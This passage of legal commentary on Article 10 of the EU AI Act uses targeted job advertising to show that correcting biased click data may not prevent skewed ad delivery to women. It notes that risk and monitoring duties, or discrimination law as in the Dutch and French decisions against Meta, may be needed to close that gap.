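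Job advertising shows the limits of Article 10. The Act lists the placing of targeted job advertisements among its high-risk uses, so a platform might have to examine its click records for bias. The platform could correct those records completely and still show an advertisement to fewer women because other advertisers had bid more to reach them. Only the Act's duties on risk and monitoring, or ordinary discrimination law, as in the Dutch and French decisions against Meta, could address that gap.
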